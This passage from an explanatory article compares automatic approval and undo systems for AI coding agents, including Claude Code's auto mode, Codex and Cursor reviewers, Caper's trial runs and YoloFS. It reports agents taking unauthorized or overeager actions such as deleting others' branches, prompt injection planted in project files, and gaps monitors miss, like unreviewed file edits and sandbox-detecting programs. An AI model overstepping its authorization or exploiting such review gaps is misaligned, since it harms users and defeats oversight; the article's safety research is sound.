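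The edits explain less than half of the misses, though. The classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it did check, probably because observations are hidden from it. The agent may have read that a branch belongs to someone else in a result that the classifier never receives, so a command to delete one precisely named branch looks reasonable even if it is the wrong branch. The classifier was more likely to block commands that deleted several branches at once, so it apparently used the size of an action as a proxy for whether it was authorized.

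The classifier was stricter when the stakes were higher, but it was still inaccurate. In requests about production systems, it blocked 34.8% of authorized actions, compared with 9.2% in lower-risk requests, and missed 74.7% of unauthorized actions.

Anthropic's 52 cases were ones that an employee had noticed, while Ji and colleagues counted every change to a wrong target, noticeable or not. They also filled their test with ambiguous requests, the kind that auto mode handles worst. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. Ji and colleagues' 81% is therefore a poor estimate for a typical day's work, as is Anthropic's 17% for a request like "clean up old branches".

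The stress test used one model and ran each request once, in an artificial environment. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, partly by giving it more facts about the repository. Nobody has published a repeat of the test on the newer version.

### How Codex and Cursor review actions

Codex's automatic review starts from a sandbox. The agent can do whatever the sandbox permits without asking, and a second agent reviews only requests to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

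| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The reviewer reduced that to three.

Unlike auto mode's classifier, this reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it can also look up missing facts without changing anything, but rarely does. It could therefore notice that an invoice had already been paid. However, this access also exposes the reviewer, like the agent, to planted text. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection and 90.3% of overeager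 ones, but OpenAI's own attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

OpenAI measured how often the reviewer blocks actions unnecessarily by giving it requests that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials rather than false alarms, because users may have approved requests out of habit that they should have denied.

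Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can open project files before it decides, so it can read a script the agent wants to run. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labeled examples from about 12 hours of its developers' own sessions, along with invented dangerous cases. Cursor also ran the same case several times and took mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

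| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools, narrow user rules, edits inside the project | Everything the sandbox permits | Commands covered by an allowlist or sandbox |
| Reviewer receives tool results | No, apart from a few added facts | Yes | It can read project files itself |
| After a denial | The agent tries again; the user steps in after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total | The agent tries again; the turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | The agent tries again; some blocks reach the user |
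| Blocking rate | 0.4% of safe calls | About 1% of reviewed calls | About 4% of reviewed calls |
| Published miss rate for overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | None |

OpenAI invented its test cases and Anthropic collected real ones, so the miss rates don't show that Codex's reviewer is better. The blocking rates also depend on what each product sends for review. A good sandbox lets harmless actions run without review, so the actions that reach the reviewer are riskier on average.

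All three designs exempt some actions from review, which is safe only if those actions are harmless. Codex could therefore have the same gap that Ji and colleagues found in auto mode. If a file inside the sandbox controls something outside it, the agent can change that file without review.

### When the approver asks a person

An automatic approver can also pass doubtful tool calls to the user instead of denying them. This brings back the human weakness that the approver was meant to remove, even though it seems cautious.

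Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. A third group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

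| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model, with doubtful cases referred to the participant | 53.9% | 10 |
| The participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, so every failure in the second group came from a person approving one of them. If the software had denied every action the model referred, it would have blocked all seven, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. The rules did worst because participants set 81% of them to "ask me" and then approved most of the unrequested actions when asked.

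Those seven actions were milder than the planted commands in Anthropic's study, and most people saw no harm in some of them. For example, more than 80% of each group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. The actions were also simulated, so nobody's money was at risk.

But people in Yan's study blocked more than half of the unrequested actions, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants had no other work to do, answered at most 18 prompts and read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which of these conditions mattered most, but a developer can control all of them. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

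## Can a step be tested before it takes effect, or undone afterwards?

Human and automatic approvers mostly judge a command by its text, which may not show what the command will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A project file called the Makefile defines what `make clean` does. In one workspace, it deletes only the `build` folder, which the next compilation recreates, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's version history.

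The request and the command are identical in both workspaces, so an approver that receives only these cannot tell the two cases apart. It could read the Makefile first, as Cursor's reviewer can, but a Makefile may call a script that calls another script, and a compiled program has no readable text. The alternative is to run the command where it can do no lasting harm and check what it did.

### How Caper tests a command

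Wu and colleagues built an approval system, Caper, that does this. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Each shell command it proposes goes through five steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command with the network off and records what the command's processes do. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report of effects.
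4. A language model reads the user's request, the history, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An approved command therefore runs only once. The verdict is now

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the report. Where other step-level guards have to predict, Caper gets its evidence by executing the action while it can still discard the result.

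The report lists lasting changes to files, attempts to use the network, output, and reads of files that hold credentials. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. On one of the two benchmarks, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw recording.

In one test, the agent proposed running a project's own dependency-checking script, `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to contact three network addresses. Those attempts failed because the network was off. The approver blocked the command.

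### Two benchmarks and a set of harmless twins

The first benchmark, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), contains 716 tasks for coding agents. In 289 tasks, an attacker has planted instructions in a project file or a tool result. Another 186 have no attacker but offer dangerous shortcuts, such as resetting a whole database to change one part of it. In the remaining 241, a note, setting or other detail in the project shows that carrying out the user's request directly would be unsafe.

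Fixed rules check the agent's commands and the resulting changes, and a language model looks for harm that the rules miss. Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 did harm least often, in 54.7% of runs, excluding runs in which the agent made no progress. The average rate of harm was 82.5% for tasks with warnings, 70.1% for planted instructions and 68.3% for shortcuts.

Wu and colleagues found that the rules raised some false alarms, such as counting a text search for a file-transfer program's name as running that program. They corrected the rules and used the 682 tasks that need only a shell. Their agent, the newer model GLM-5.3-Flash, was judged to have done harm in 22.9% of these tasks under the original rules and 19.7% under the corrected ones.

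The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, uses 13 small projects from the tests of YoloFS, a file system for agents. The user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. The researchers hid the harm in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program, which gave 102 dangerous tasks. Each has a harmless twin with the same request and command but different tool code. An approver that blocks every unfamiliar tool would therefore do well on the dangerous tasks and badly on the twins.

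### What Caper caught and what it cost

The table compares Caper with six existing systems, all with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. CARE checks commands mainly against fixed rules, and gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are general safety classifiers. "Harm" and "done safely" are measured as shares of tasks.

| System | SABER: harm | SABER: done safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: done safely | Safe twins blocked |
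|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
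| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The approvers that read only text were of little use on YoloFS-Ext. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing, so it blocked no twins either. Harm was more common with TS-Guard than with no approver. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all commands but stopped the harmful one in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, so it may have kept the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

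The auto mode figures come from the official Claude Code program running with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so they don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. The fairer comparison is with Caper inside Claude Code, which used the same two models. On SABER, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut harm by about a third, from 14.8% to 10.0% of tasks. On YoloFS-Ext, the rate dropped much further, from 62.7% to 6.9%.

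Caper is also more intrusive than the 1.0% suggests, because that figure covers only the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks, so at least five of those tasks must have been safe twins. On SABER, it blocked 23.7% of commands, and the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%. All SABER tasks contain a danger, so the blocking rate in ordinary work would probably be lower, but nobody has measured it.

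The delay is modest. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

### Predicted and observed effects

An older way to avoid real damage is to have a language model simulate the result. In ToolEmu (2024), Ruan and colleagues used a model to simulate each tool, so that they could look for risky behavior without building or running the tools. Wu and colleagues point out that this produces the model's prediction of what a call will do. For `make clean`, a model would probably predict that the command deletes temporary files.

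They tested a stronger kind of prediction, in which GPT-5.6 Luna first read the command and the files it refers to, up to three levels deep. These are the results on YoloFS-Ext:

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks with harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
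| The same, without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions prevented about as much harm as observations, with a gap of only four tasks out of 102, but they led to more false alarms. Predictions left the approver unsure, so it blocked most of the harmless tools, including every compiled one.

Harm occurred in 3 of the tasks where a tool overwrote a file when the report included the changed lines, and in 10 when it showed only that the file's size had changed.

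Good evidence doesn't make up for a poor approver. With a weaker model as the approver, adding the report cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Some evidence is indirect. In one case, Caper blocked a database migration because the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The block was correct because the command had dropped three tables, but harmless compaction can also shrink a database.

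### Reviewing changes after the fact

Caper makes its decision after every command. The user can also decide later, if the changes are still reversible. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *GoEX*, arguing that people can judge an outcome more easily than the code that produces it. Their system could hold a database transaction open until the user accepted it, and it kept old versions of files in Git. For other services, a developer supplied a reverse action or a language model wrote one, with no guarantee that it would work. Where undo was impossible, the system relied on "damage confinement", limiting the agent's access in advance, for example by allowing it to read email but not send it.

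YoloFS, the system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, builds undo into the file system. The agent's changes go to a staging area and reach the real files only when the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. If the agent reads a password, returning to a snapshot can't undo that, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places.

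On 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude Code with YoloFS detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it wrongly treated the damage as part of the task. In one case, it treated a deployment script's deletion of the source folder after copying it as normal. The user could still reject the change. On 112 routine file tasks, users had to make an average of 0.4 decisions per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 with Claude Code alone.

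In the Caper study, the agent using YoloFS reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. Wu and colleagues conclude that the judgment should come from outside the agent. But their overall harm rate of 35.3% includes damage that was still in the staging area when the agent finished. A user might have rejected some of it, since a list of deleted files is easier to judge than the command `./tool`.

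### Holding back emails and payments

Software can delay sending a message, which a staging area for files can't take back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The Atomix system makes the bookings immediately and cancels them if a later step fails. It holds the email until everything else has succeeded and tells the agent that the message is in a queue. In a test, it stopped all 500 emails that should not go out and sent all 500 that should. This works only if someone has correctly marked the email tool as irreversible.

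The delay also allows a check of the whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps outgoing actions in an "effect outbox", along with a record of the data behind each one. For the cleaning agent, that record would show that the €2,300 came from the firm's private file. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its test before any harm took effect, while imitations of existing defenses stopped 14. The researchers wrote both the workflows and the imitations, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how Cordon would perform elsewhere.

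An outbox can't hold everything until the end of a task. An agent negotiating a price, for example, needs the reply to its first email before it can write the second.

### How undo can fail

Ordinary accidents often can't be fully undone. YoloFS draws on public reports of file damage and leaks, and 40% of those with a known outcome describe a partly or wholly permanent loss.

Classical planning theory calls an action reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state, as *POLAR* (2026) explains. That definition doesn't cover anything that happens between the action and its reversal. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a case in which an agent edits a file and someone else then changes another paragraph. Restoring the old file erased that person's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the later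 one. When both edits affected the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

The same problem occurred in a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that had been added since.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state, the agent or user must have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Such conditions are hard to apply to real tools. The researchers sorted 536 tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. When one researcher reviewed 148 of these tools with help from an AI system, the new rating matched the old one for only 75, and most of the others were rated harder to reverse than before.

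Restoring the agent itself can cause a different kind of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat external actions unless the system has recorded which ones already took effect. If the harness returned the vendor agent to a point before it made the payments, the agent would have no record of them and could pay again.

The usual substitute for undoing an action is compensation, a further action that offsets the first. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after an email and paying a fee to cancel a ticket. The recipient has still read the first email, and the cancellation may fail. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in such systems and finds that rollback of outside effects, such as payments, is even rarer.

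### What a trial run can miss

A trial run might well have prevented Codex's deletions in July. If the container had held the user's home directory, the report would have shown a mass deletion of personal files, whatever value the command used for `HOME`.

The PocketOS deletion would have been harder to judge, because the storage was on another company's servers. With the network off, Caper could show that a command tried to contact the hosting provider, but not what the provider would have done. Patil and colleagues suggest that services offer a "dry run", which shows what a request would change without carrying it out. Some cloud platforms already offer this.

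Containers also differ from live systems. Hu and colleagues note that their test containers lack cloud permissions, multiple users and long-running services, so a command that is harmless in the test might interfere with another user's job on a live system.

A command can also cause harm after its trial ends. A command that schedules a task for midnight finishes within a second, and the report can show the new entry but not what the task will do. An attacker could also write a program that does nothing harmful when it detects a sandbox, or spread the damage over several commands. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

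Caper also tests only shell commands, on the grounds that a file edit already shows what it changes. File edits therefore go untested, which leaves a gap like the one Ji and colleagues found in auto mode, where an edit to a project file could cancel a job.

### Remedies for the five calls

The table applies these remedies to the five calls rated earlier for risk.

| Call | Test it first? | Hold it back? | Undo it? |
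|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Yes, the approver can decide before the agent receives the text | Only briefly, since the agent needs the text to continue | No, the agent can't unread it |
| Editing a project file | Yes | Yes, in a staging area | Yes, from a snapshot, if the software protects later edits |
| Force-pushing over a shared branch | Only on a copy of the shared repository | Yes | Often, if someone still has the old version, but colleagues may have built on the new one |
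| Emailing a customer | Only the recipient and the text | Yes, in an outbox | No, the agent can only send a correction |
| Making a payment | Only with a test copy of the bank | Yes, as a draft | Only through a refund, if the bank or the recipient cooperates |

Mistakes in the last two calls are easiest to correct before the action leaves the firm. In the vendor example, the bank's draft queue already holds payments before they are sent, so the manager can delete the draft if the agent tries to pay an invoice twice. Once the second payment is sent, the firm has to ask the vendor for its money back.
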